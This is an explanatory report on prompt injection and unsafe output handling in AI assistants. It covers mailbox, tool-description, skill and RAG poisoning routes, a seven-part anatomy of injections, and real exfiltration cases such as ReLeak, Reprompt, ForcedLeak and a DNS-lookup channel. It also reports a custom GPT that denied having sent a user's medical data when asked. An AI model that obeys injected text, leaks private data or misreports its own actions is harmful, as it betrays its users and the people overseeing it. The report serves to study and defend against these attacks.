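# Prompt injection and unsafe output handling in AI assistants

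## How an assistant turns text into actions and displayed content

An AI assistant is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model reads a sequence of text and continues it. The software supplies the text and acts on the continuation, which lets the assistant fetch mail, search the web, save files and send messages. This arrangement creates two security problems. Prompt injection is content from someone without authority over the assistant that makes it do something its user or operator (whoever built and configured the assistant) did not ask for. Unsafe output handling is passing the model's output to another program, such as a browser or a database, without the checks that text from a stranger would need. Both problems can do little harm when the model can only chat, and most of the damage becomes possible once the software brings in material from strangers and acts on what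 the model writes.

### One request, from mailbox to briefing

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's mailbox and files, and the user asks it to summarise today's mail and prepare a briefing document with links and charts. Twelve messages have come in, eleven from colleagues and one from an outsider.

Before the user types anything, the operator writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that set out the assistant's job and rules. The operator also declares the available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* notes that these declarations also go into the system message as text for the model to read. The user's request comes after them.

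A programmer sees the model's input as a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, the software converts this list into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), usually with special control tokens to mark where each role begins and ends. This sequence is the context. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write it as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data: retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, stored memories and replies from other AI agents. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

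The model receives the notation's three slots as a single string. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", concludes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably rank the importance of instructions by their source. Vendors publish an order of precedence. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary of vendors' documents, the operator's prompt has high authority, the user's message has medium authority, and tool results, web pages, uploaded files and text quoted inside a user's message have none. This ranking describes how a model should behave, and training makes that behaviour more likely, but nothing in the token sequence enforces it.

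So far the context contains no mail. The mail arrives through a tool call, which is structured output that the surrounding software executes. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own; it emits a request, and other code does the work. For the briefing, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The model emits a call that names the mail-reading tool and gives today's date as its argument.
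2. The software queries the mailbox and adds all twelve messages to the context. In Anthropic's interface they travel in a message with the user role, inside a block that labels them as a tool result.
3. The model continues the longer sequence, which now includes the outsider's text. It emits further calls: a file search for last month's sales figures, a short program to draw a chart, a request to write the document.
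4. Once the output contains no more calls, the software treats it as the final answer and passes it on for display.

Some tools run on the vendor's servers. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution this way, and the model can make several rounds of calls before the operator's software receives a response.

The software can check the form of a tool call. For instance, OpenAI's strict mode makes the arguments conform to the declared schema, so a field for an email address will hold a string. If the schema requires only a string, the address could still belong to an outsider instead of the user's manager.

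The assistant often writes its final answer in Markdown, a notation in which a few characters turn a phrase into a heading, a link or an image. A renderer, the program that turns the assistant's output into what the user sees, converts the Markdown into a web page. For the briefing, a file writer similarly produces a Word or PDF document. Both programs will output any correctly formatted image or link, and the tokens carry no record of whose wording led to them.

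### Where the outsider's text enters and where output takes effect

The outsider sent one message, but his text has more ways in than the message body.

- **The message.** The subject line and the body both reach the model, including any text that the mail program does not show to a human reader. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a public contest against a simulated mail assistant, where some teams put their instructions in the subject and kept the body looking normal.
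- **Whatever the message carries or points to.** Attachments and pictures count if the assistant opens them, and so do web pages if it follows the links.
- **Calendar invitations.** The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) covers a flaw, since repaired, in which instructions lay in an invitation's description until the user asked Google's assistant about the day's meetings.
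- **The user's own files.** An attachment that the user saved last month, or a shared document that the outsider can edit, turns up in a file search among the user's own work.
- **The assistant's earlier output.** A summary that repeats the outsider's wording goes back into the context when the model drafts the briefing. A stored memory or yesterday's briefing can carry the wording into a later session.

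At the other end, output takes effect in more places than the chat window.

| Output | What acts on it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the summary | The user, who reads and believes them | A false alarm, or a fraudster's phone number |
| A link in the reply or the briefing | The browser, after a click | The user lands on the outsider's site, and the address may carry private data |
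| The address of an image | The renderer, with no click | The request for the image carries whatever the address contains |
| A search of mail or files | The assistant's software | More private material enters the context |
| A web search or page fetch | The assistant's software | The query leaves the company, and new outside text comes back |
| A message or calendar event | The mail or calendar service | Other people receive or see it |
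| The briefing file | Office programs and preview services | They process its links, remote images or formulas |
| Code that draws a chart | An interpreter | Anything that the interpreter's surroundings permit |
| A file name or path | The file system | A write to the wrong place |

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, calls unsafe output handling "improper output handling." Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists system shells, browsers, database queries, file paths and e-mail templates as places where unchecked output does harm across applications generally.

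Three rows of the table match vulnerabilities that Cato AI Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Cato published the findings on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Each demonstration began with an e-mail from an attacker. In one, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched. In another, Copilot put the information into links inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files it generated, and Microsoft's background services followed those links. In the third, Copilot ran Python code that sent the data out of a supposedly isolated interpreter. The victim did not have to open the e-mail, click anything or approve an action. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the background services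 could transmit the data from a saved file even after the chat ended. Microsoft patched all three vulnerabilities between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

### Source, sink and the lethal trifecta

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes attacks on assistants with terms that security engineers already used for tracing bad input through a program. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an assistant, the source is usually untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone outside the user's and operator's control could have written or altered. The sink is usually an action such as following a link or sending information to a third party.

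Whether an action is harmful can depend on its context. Writing an event to a private calendar is harmless, but in the Gemini flaw, the assistant wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new event that the attacker could read under many companies' calendar settings. The same service can also be both a source and a sink. A mailbox, for example, is a source when the assistant reads from it and a sink when the assistant sends from it.

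*Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which tracks how data flows through assistants, defines sources and sinks more narrowly than OpenAI does. In that paper, a source is a tool call whose output may bring attacker-controlled data into the context, and a sink is a tool call whose input can cause side effects. These definitions suit a study of tool calls, but they leave out the renderer, which can load an image from the final answer without a tool call, so OpenAI's wider definition fits this report better.

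*Ghost in the Agent* shows how varied the route from source to sink can be. Its test set of 400 scenarios includes cases where the attacker's words reach the sink verbatim and cases where they arrive reworded after several steps. In others, the attacker's content only affects which action the assistant takes, or resurfaces in a later session or through another agent. In the briefing, the outsider's link might appear unchanged in the document. Or his message might only cause the assistant to open a salary file that it would otherwise have left alone. A filter that looks for copied text would miss this because none of his words appear in the output. Lecture slides from UT Austin also allow for an accident instead of an attacker, such as a stale file that misleads the assistant.

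Willison gives a more specific test for data theft. His "lethal trifecta" is the combination, in one assistant, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send the private data out. The mail-briefing assistant has all three, though nobody set out to make it risky. The mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to it, and a single image address is enough to send data out. Whether removing one of the three makes an assistant safe is a separate question. The trifecta covers only theft, not other harms such as an assistant deleting files on an outsider's instructions.

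### What the attacker can touch

The attacker in the briefing example is an outsider with an e-mail account. He cannot edit the system prompt or the user's request. He has no password to the user's account, no access to the model's internals and no say over the software. Damianakis and Psounis assume much the same of a third-party attacker. He controls one piece of data that the system will later take in, and he knows what kind of assistant he faces but not the exact wording of its instructions. (They also treat the case where the attacker is the user himself.)

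The attacker cannot choose when the assistant retrieves his message, because that depends on what the user asks for. He does have general knowledge of the system, because vendors and researchers publish how their products and defences work, and he could probably rehearse on his own copy of a commercial assistant.

The LLMail-Inject contest tested what attackers could do with such limited access. Participants could submit only the subject and body of an e-mail. They knew which defences were in place, but they could not see the assistant's output, its system prompt or the exact names of its tools. They had to make the assistant send an unauthorised message, which at the hardest level had to contain a profit forecast from somebody else's e-mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues collected 208,095 distinct prompts from 839 participants. About 29,000 of the prompts (14%) triggered the tool call, and about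 3,000 (1.4%) both triggered it and evaded the defences.

Those shares are a poor guide to the risk of any current product. The contest used two fairly small models in late 2024 and early 2025, and the organisers told participants after every attempt which goals they had met, feedback that real attackers don't get from their victims. The result does show that an assistant's ability to send e-mail can be enough for an attack to succeed.

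### Steering the model and trusting its output

The outsider can get data out of the briefing only if his text steers the model and the software then acts on the model's output as though it were safe. These failures occur in separate components, and either can happen without the other.

An injection can steer ChatGPT's model without the surrounding software trusting the model's output. OpenAI writes that most attempts to make ChatGPT pass on secrets from a conversation fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it built a check called Safe Url, which detects when an address would send information from the conversation to a third party. The software then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the assistant to find another way. The model has already written the leaking address by then, but the data isn't sent unless the user agrees.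 OpenAI calls successful injections of this kind rare but gives no count.

Checking outgoing addresses does not prevent harm caused by the text an assistant displays. Permiso Security found that a crafted e-mail could alter the text of Copilot's summaries, according to Mynavi News' *Copilotに フィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026). The attack did not always succeed, but when it did, the attacker's message appeared to come from the assistant. Users whose employers have taught them to distrust e-mail may well trust the assistant. This can happen even when the display software works correctly. OWASP calls misplaced trust in a model's answers "overreliance" and treats it separately from improper output handling.

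The reverse case can occur without an outsider. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company lets its users query a database through a chat window. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the software runs it without checking it. The model followed the person it was supposed to follow, and the fault lies in the software. The briefing assistant could fail in the same way over an innocent message. If a colleague's e-mail about the company website quotes some page code and the summary repeats it, an unsafe renderer might run the code instead of displaying it.

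An attacker can exploit misplaced trust without giving the model any instruction. In August, Willison (2026) described an exploit against a coding agent, then corrected himself after a reader objected. The model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, and the exploit had come from the agent's environment. He now calls it a "confused environment" attack.

Willison lists more than a dozen assistants from which researchers had shown they could extract data. He notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data left. This kind of fix removes a sink but leaves the model as easy to steer as before. The ReLeak researchers had found an earlier vulnerability in Copilot, EchoLeak, in 2025. More than a year later, after Microsoft had strengthened its defences, they could still steer Copilot by e-mail, and it had gained new ways to send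 data out.

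## What prompt injection is

A prompt injection is text that steers an AI assistant even though the person who wrote it has no authority over the assistant. The text does not have to look like a command or be hidden. If an outsider sends an e-mail meant to steer the assistant and the assistant does not follow it, the e-mail is only an attempted injection.

Some security writers use the term for a weakness in an application. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes prompt injection as the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one prompt. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes developers who join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. The NCSC published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. The mail-briefing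 assistant has a prompt-injection problem by either account, even before a hostile message arrives. This use of the term is helpful for warning developers, but not for deciding whether a particular message was an injection.

### Origin of the name, and the indirect form

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which commented on examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Developers built services on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed. Goodside's fixed instruction asked for a translation from English to French. For the sentence to translate, he entered one telling the model to ignore that instruction and print a joke phrase, and the model printed it. It did so again after he added a warning to the fixed instruction that the text might contain tricks.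 Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

Earlier, in May 2022, the security company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". McHugh (2026), a member of the Preamble team, gives this account in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. He has an interest in the company receiving credit, but Rehberger also credits it with the discovery.

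In those first cases, the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could also affect other people's sessions remotely by placing text where an assistant was likely to retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page open in the user's browser, and text on that page that was invisible to the user could still steer the chat.

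Direct injection arrives through the user's own input. The user's authority over the assistant is limited. A customer of a translation service, for example, may choose the sentence to translate, but the operator has not given them the right to make the service do something else.

### Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and misinformation

A jailbreak gets a model to break safety rules that its vendor trained into it, usually at the request of a user who wants the forbidden output. An injection doesn't have to break any such rule. When the mail assistant sends a salary file to an outsider, it is doing one of its ordinary jobs, but the wrong person chose the file and the recipient. An attack can be both, since an outsider may put a jailbreak in his e-mail to overcome a refusal. McHugh notes that OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Willison treats them as separate.

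In training-data poisoning, an attacker plants text that a developer later trains on. Training builds the fault into the model's parameters, where it stays whatever the context contains. Prompt injection doesn't change the parameters, so its influence ends when the outsider's message is deleted, unless the assistant has already copied it into a memory or a file. Greshake and colleagues liken indirect injection to backdoors planted through training data, but point out that injection takes less skill and money and almost no control over the model. The word "poisoning" causes some confusion because people also use it for hostile documents planted in a collection that an assistant searches. Those documents reach the model through its context, so using them to steer the model is prompt injection.

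An assistant can repeat misinformation without prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues observed that by early 2023, search chatbots were making factual errors and citing one another's mistakes without any hostile prompting. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, and the assistant repeats them, it has done what the user asked. It would be an injection if the page's author got the assistant to leave out other sources or insert an advertisement, though the user may read the same false sentence in either case.

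### The parts of an injection

Security engineers describe older exploits by their components, but they mostly record prompt injections as verbatim strings. In August 2026, McHugh proposed a model of prompt injection with seven components. Five are parts of the hostile content, and the other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, describe its surroundings. The right-hand column below applies the model to the mail-briefing assistant.

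| Component | What it does | In the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Gives the text a believable setting, so that people accept it and the assistant retrieves it | A supplier's query about an order |
| Delivery vector | Brings the text to the model, directly or indirectly | Indirect, by e-mail |
| Concealment | Hides the text from people or filters | White lettering under the signature |
| Context-break | Makes later text look like a new instruction | Wording that implies the summary is finished |
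| Privilege escalation | Overcomes a refusal, or turns existing permissions to the attacker's use | The assistant's own right to search files |
| Payload | States what the attacker wants | Find last month's sales figures |
| Return channel | Carries the result back to him | An image address in the briefing |

Most injections lack some of these. A plain e-mail can work without concealment, and an attacker who wants files deleted needs no return channel. McHugh divides privilege escalation into alignment bypass, which defeats refusal training, and capability abuse, which uses the assistant's existing permissions for the attacker's purposes. This distinction also separates many jailbreaks from many injections. He classes EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Copilot, mainly as capability abuse, because Copilot already had access to the data attackers could extract.

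Under McHugh's rules, analysts label what the attacker wanted, regardless of wording. They give two messages with no words in common the same payload label if both are meant to obtain the same customer record. This is useful when an attacker switches to wording that a filter hasn't learned. McHugh offers the scheme as a description and has not shown that it improves detection. He cites an experiment in which a different taxonomy raised a model's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0%, but concedes that this does not validate his own seven fields. He also expects analysts to disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins.

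### Hard cases

A colleague's e-mail that ends with "Please reply by Friday" is not a prompt injection, even though it contains an instruction and the colleague has no authority over the user's assistant. If the user asked for a summary, the assistant should mention the deadline. If the user asked it to deal with routine mail, it may draft a reply on the user's authority, taking only the deadline from the e-mail.

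But suppose the user wanted only a summary and the assistant also sent a reply. The colleague's sentence then caused an action that nobody with authority had asked for, even though nobody attacked anything. The definition covers this as an accidental injection, though perhaps uncomfortably, and an attacker could use the same weakness on purpose. Banning the assistant from following any instruction found in a message would prevent it, but the assistant could then no longer handle the user's mail. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a more nuanced policy has to identify the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them the assistant should follow.

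That decision is difficult when the sender lies about his authority. OpenAI has published an e-mail that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like office correspondence, with mentions of budgets and a meeting the previous Thursday, and a request for role descriptions by Wednesday. Among these items, the sender claims that the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked in 50% of tests when the user asked for deep research on the day's e-mails and told ChatGPT to check every source about his new-employee process. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, and such a broad request probably helped the attacker. The result shows that the method could work, but it is weak evidence of how often it would succeed against ChatGPT now.

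Only this e-mail is an injection, although the colleague's also contains a polite request with a deadline. Its sender could not grant the permission he claimed, and the user had asked for research, which does not include giving anyone an employee's address. A reader can tell little of this from the wording without knowing whether the meeting took place and whether the company has such a compliance system. OpenAI says that filtering such messages amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares the assistant to a customer-service worker whose employer limits the refunds he can give because some callers will deceive him.

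Sometimes users enter the hostile text themselves. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an attack that begins with a prompt that a stranger could advertise online as a productivity aid or a way to unlock paid features. After a user pasted it into ChatGPT, summaries of their later messages or text from their uploaded files could go to the attacker's server. ChatGPT ran code in an isolated environment that blocked ordinary internet connections but allowed domain name look-ups, so the researchers encoded the data in the names being looked up. They could also send commands back through the same channel and run them inside the environment. ChatGPT raised no warning because the model treated the environment as unable to send data out. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's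 *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reports that it is unknown whether anyone exploited it before then.

The user submitted the copied prompt, but a stranger wrote it and the user didn't know what it would do, so it still counts as prompt injection. It is direct because it came through the user's own input, but not everyone uses the term this way. Greshake and colleagues described copied prompts in 2023 as a "user-driven" way to deliver an indirect injection, and McHugh reserves "direct" for cases where the attacker is the user. Under either label, the text occupies the user's place in the context and has the user's authority, so even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would follow it.

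Check Point Research also put the hostile instructions into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. This one posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described his symptoms, and the attacker's server received his name and the medical assessment. When asked, ChatGPT denied having sent the data anywhere. The attacker here is the operator, who may set the assistant's instructions but not read its users' conversations. The case is therefore closer to a dishonest app than to an injection, though the same fix protects users from both.

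With some assistants, a link can enter a request on the user's behalf. Copilot's web address accepted a parameter called q, and Copilot ran any text placed there as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. *Reprompt* (2026), published in January by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack that needs one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The text in the link made Copilot fetch an address on the attacker's server, with personal details written into the address. Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive data from only the first such request, so the researchers had Copilot make every request twice. The server's replies contained further instructions, each of which could build on what Copilot had already revealed, and the exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which affected the personal version of Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot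 for companies. In June, Taler (2026) reported in *SearchLeak* that the company version could also be attacked through a link.

Reprompt starts as a direct injection, when the link's text arrives as the user's input, and becomes an indirect one when Copilot reads the server's replies. The Hacker News attributes it to the AI system's inability to distinguish instructions a user entered from those sent in a request. That explains the later stages well, but the first stage didn't require any confusion in the model, because Copilot's own software presented the link's text as the user's request. Ordinary code can prevent this, for instance by waiting until the user has read and confirmed the text.

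### Why a model has no parameterised query

Willison took the name from SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting in whatever a user typed. A user who types a quotation mark and then a command can close the field early and make the database run the command. A parameterised query prevents this because the program sends the query with a placeholder and passes the user's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value whatever it contains.

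When he named the attack, Willison hoped for a model with two such inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and had no idea how to beat this reliably. By April 2023 he thought the two-input solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. The argument for that view has four premises:

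1. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens.
2. Training determines which passages the model treats as instructions. No fixed rule does.
3. No amount of training guarantees the right treatment of every possible input.
4. Useful tasks require the model to act on what it reads, so developers cannot simply stop the data from influencing it.

If these hold, nothing inside the model can do for a prompt what a placeholder does for a query.

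**Role markers.** The markers that set off each role in the context can't serve as the placeholder, because they are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Separate input fields at the interface don't prevent injection either. A reader of Willison's first post pointed out that one GPT-3 model already took an instruction and an input as separate parameters, and attackers could still inject through the input.

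In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how role markers affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical web text in the markers for different roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from that activity. Since the text was the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the marker. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text.

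Text that sounded like a user's request behaved similarly inside tool-result markers, scoring 88% as user text and 9% as tool output in one model. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation does not prove that the confusion causes the leaks, but the experiments are good evidence for the second premise because writing style outweighed the marker.

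**Separate encodings.** A designer can challenge the first premise by giving instructions and data different forms from the start. Models convert each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is normally the same wherever the token occurs. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees, so that each successive pair of numbers (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software decides which tokens are data. An outsider can always type something that resembles a marker in his e-mail, but he cannot change the software's decision from there.

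With ASIDE's rotation, indirect attacks succeeded less often than they did against ordinary models that had markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. Averaged over the models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. In the Llama 3.1 model that the researchers analysed most closely, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly from the first layer. When they restored the injected words' ordinary vectors, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often, so the encoding itself made a difference.

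Some attacks still succeeded, and for one small Llama model they succeeded slightly more often on one of the benchmarks. Zverev and colleagues left out any training against attacks to isolate the effect of the rotation, so a product could probably do better. They also tested only single exchanges on fairly small models. The rotation can't dictate the response. A database handles values by a fixed rule, while an ASIDE model still has to learn from examples how to respond to rotated tokens. Engineers can therefore change the design that gives the model a single undifferentiated sequence, but the model will still rely on learned behaviour.

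Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove the third premise formally in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They require a property called semantic-faithful control. When untrusted text follows a trusted instruction, rewording that text without changing its meaning should not change the model's decisions about refusals, tool calls or memory writes. Published attacks already violate this property in real models by adding a meaningless string of characters to a harmful request, which turns a refusal into compliance.

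Part of their proof limits how accurately any detector can tell from the model's internal state whether a passage is trusted. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of internal state lie, from 0 when they are distributed identically to 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. In an ordinary model the initial vectors certainly overlap, because "the" has the same vector in an instruction and in an e-mail. Pant and colleagues assume that the internal states in later layers overlap too. They add that training covers finitely many phrasings and an attacker can always produce new ones, so training cannot guarantee that the model will treat all phrasings alike.

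The result is narrower than the paper's talk of impossibility suggests, because being unable to certify any model does not show that every model has an input on which it fails. The property also differs from resistance to injection. A model that obeyed the outsider's request in every possible phrasing would satisfy it completely, and the false business e-mail worked because of its meaning, without any encoding trick. ASIDE's internal states kept instructions and data apart on the researchers' test prompts, but some attacks still succeeded, so recognising where text came from is not enough to prevent injection. The third premise is best supported in its simplest form, that nobody has a method for checking a learned behaviour against every text a stranger might write.

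**Acting on what the model reads.** A database can store a name without interpreting it, so a program can use a placeholder without losing any functionality, but an assistant has to interpret an e-mail to summarise it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides text instructing the model to approve him. The developers can't prevent the CV from affecting the score, because the tool is supposed to judge the CV. Some tasks even require the assistant to follow instructions that somebody else wrote, as when a user asks it to set up a program according to the manual. Zverev and colleagues limit their method to systems where the roles are known in advance, such as an e-mail client that always treats messages as data, and exclude general-purpose chatbots.

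Yet the fourth premise is much weaker for influence over actions than for influence over meaning. The CV has to affect the score, but it doesn't have to affect whom the tool e-mails. The software around the model can enforce that limit without solving the problem inside the model, and Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt systems in which an external policy engine authorises tool calls. They also exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders with a constrained interface between them, and models that structurally block attention from untrusted text to the parts that make decisions. The argument therefore shows a limit on one kind of model and leaves open what a whole system can guarantee.

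David C reaches a similar position through the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fully remove the risk. He advises developers to limit what a deceived assistant can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also likes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. In the mailbox example, an assistant that had opened the outsider's message would lose access to the sales figures, because the outsider cannot see them.

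That rule would have prevented the theft in the briefing example, but it would also block some legitimate work, such as answering a customer's question from the company's files. It would not protect the summary, because the outsider could still get the assistant to omit a colleague's warning about him. A check on tool calls would not catch that omission, since leaving out text requires no tool call.

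## How malicious text reaches an assistant

An outsider who wants to influence an assistant has to put text somewhere the assistant's software will read it, such as a mailbox or a web page.

### Places where strangers can write

A mailbox is the most exposed channel, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. The assistant reads a message when the user asks for a summary or when a search of the mailbox finds it. People ask for summaries so that they don't have to open the messages themselves. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may even work without any direct input from the user.

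Strangers can also submit support tickets and enquiry forms, which the company then stores among its own records. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which draws on a white paper by the security vendor Noma, describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, the assistant in Salesforce's customer database. The attacker filled in a public sales enquiry form, and Salesforce stored the text as a customer record. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, it followed the instructions in the record, looked up sensitive data and sent it out. An employee who opened the record could have read the instructions, but by then they looked like company data.

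The people who can edit a shared document may include suppliers or former colleagues. The assistant reads the document when the user names it or when a file search matches it. Users seldom see the document's metadata, such as its title, author and picture descriptions. Whether the assistant sees the metadata depends on how its software extracts the text. The DockerDash attack, which Noma also cites, used the metadata of a Docker image, a packaged program that developers download and run. When Docker's assistant Gordon inspected the image, it read instructions in the metadata and ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

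A stranger can put malicious text on someone else's website by posting a comment or a review. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this kind of user-written content. An assistant reads a page when the user supplies its address or when a search returns it. After a search, the user may see only the finished answer and perhaps a link to a page they didn't choose.

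Public code repositories accept proposed changes and problem reports from strangers. A coding assistant reads these, along with documentation and code comments, whenever they seem relevant to a task. The developer can inspect all of this text but rarely reads every library's documentation. In a case named ContextCrush, a developer asked the coding tool Cursor for help, and Cursor fetched documentation from a poisoned library. The documentation contained hidden instructions to read local files and paste their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. The developer saw what looked like ordinary coding help. In another case, an attacker used a proposed change on GitHub to hijack Amazon's Q extension for a code editor and instruct it to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

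Malicious text can reach an assistant through the descriptions of its tools. Many assistants connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the assistant's application sends the model the descriptions of all configured tools with the user's query. A tool's publisher can therefore add text to the model's context on every request, even if the assistant never calls the tool. Hostile text in a description is known as tool poisoning, and users may miss it because they may see little more than the tool's name.

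The publisher can also change a tool after people trust it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes postmark-mcp, a server that had fifteen clean versions before its publisher added a line that leaked data. That line was ordinary malicious code, but an update can change a tool's description just as easily, and some installations fetch the newest version each time the assistant starts. Sometimes the publisher disappears. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that the security vendor Ox checked 5,095 host names from three public MCP registries. Over 2% no longer led to a server, and some of those were for sale, so a buyer could impersonate the missing server.

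A skill is a set of written instructions that an assistant loads to learn a particular job. Its author might be anyone who has published to a skill catalogue. Users install skills for the assistant to obey, so a hostile skill is hard to tell from a useful one by its form. The user can read the file beforehand and can often see when the assistant loads it. But, as Help Net Security explains, tracing a later deletion or e-mail to one sentence in the skill is guesswork. Most skills are static files that change only when somebody updates them by hand, which is an advantage over MCP servers.

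### Getting retrieved, then getting followed

In the mail-briefing example, all twelve of the day's messages fit into the context. A company archive doesn't, so the software has to choose a few passages from it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works as follows:

1. **Splitting.** The software cuts each document into passages, often called chunks.
2. **Embedding.** An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, with passages of similar meaning pointing in similar directions.
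3. **Ranking.** The same model turns the user's question into a vector. The software compares it with every passage, usually by cosine similarity, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which runs from −1 to 1. It keeps the K highest-scoring passages, perhaps five or ten. Many systems then have a second model, a reranker, put these in a better order.
4. **Insertion.** The software copies the best passages into the context beside the question, and the assistant's model writes an answer.

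An attacker who plants a document in the archive must get it retrieved before its instructions can have any effect. The chance of success is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance that the model follows the retrieved passage. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested this with one poisoned document per question. The document reached the top ten results for 84.6% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 57.5%. If no attack succeeded without retrieval, the model followed about two-thirds of the poisoned documents it received.

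A malicious passage must match the user's question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must also steer the model. These requirements conflict. An order to forward a salary file doesn't resemble a question about travel expenses, so it ranks low. Attackers therefore write the passage in two parts, one for each purpose. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes this design in PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024.

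Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested how much the matching part matters. They used 11 public document collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 questions for each. For every question, they planted one hostile item and checked whether it reached the top five search results. The steering part, which they call the attack fragment, told the model to answer "Yes" to everything. On its own, it never reached the top five in any collection.

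They then put a short trigger fragment in front of it. Their program had no access to the collection or the embedding model's internals, but it had the question and could request embeddings. It tried thousands of random token sequences, kept the 20% that brought the item closest to the question, and generated the next batch to resemble those. With five to ten tokens, retrieval was nearly perfect on seven collections. On the harder collections, about 15 tokens typically raised the retrieval rate above 80%. Putting the question itself in front, a simpler method from earlier research, reached only about 20% on one of these. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question at commercial prices.

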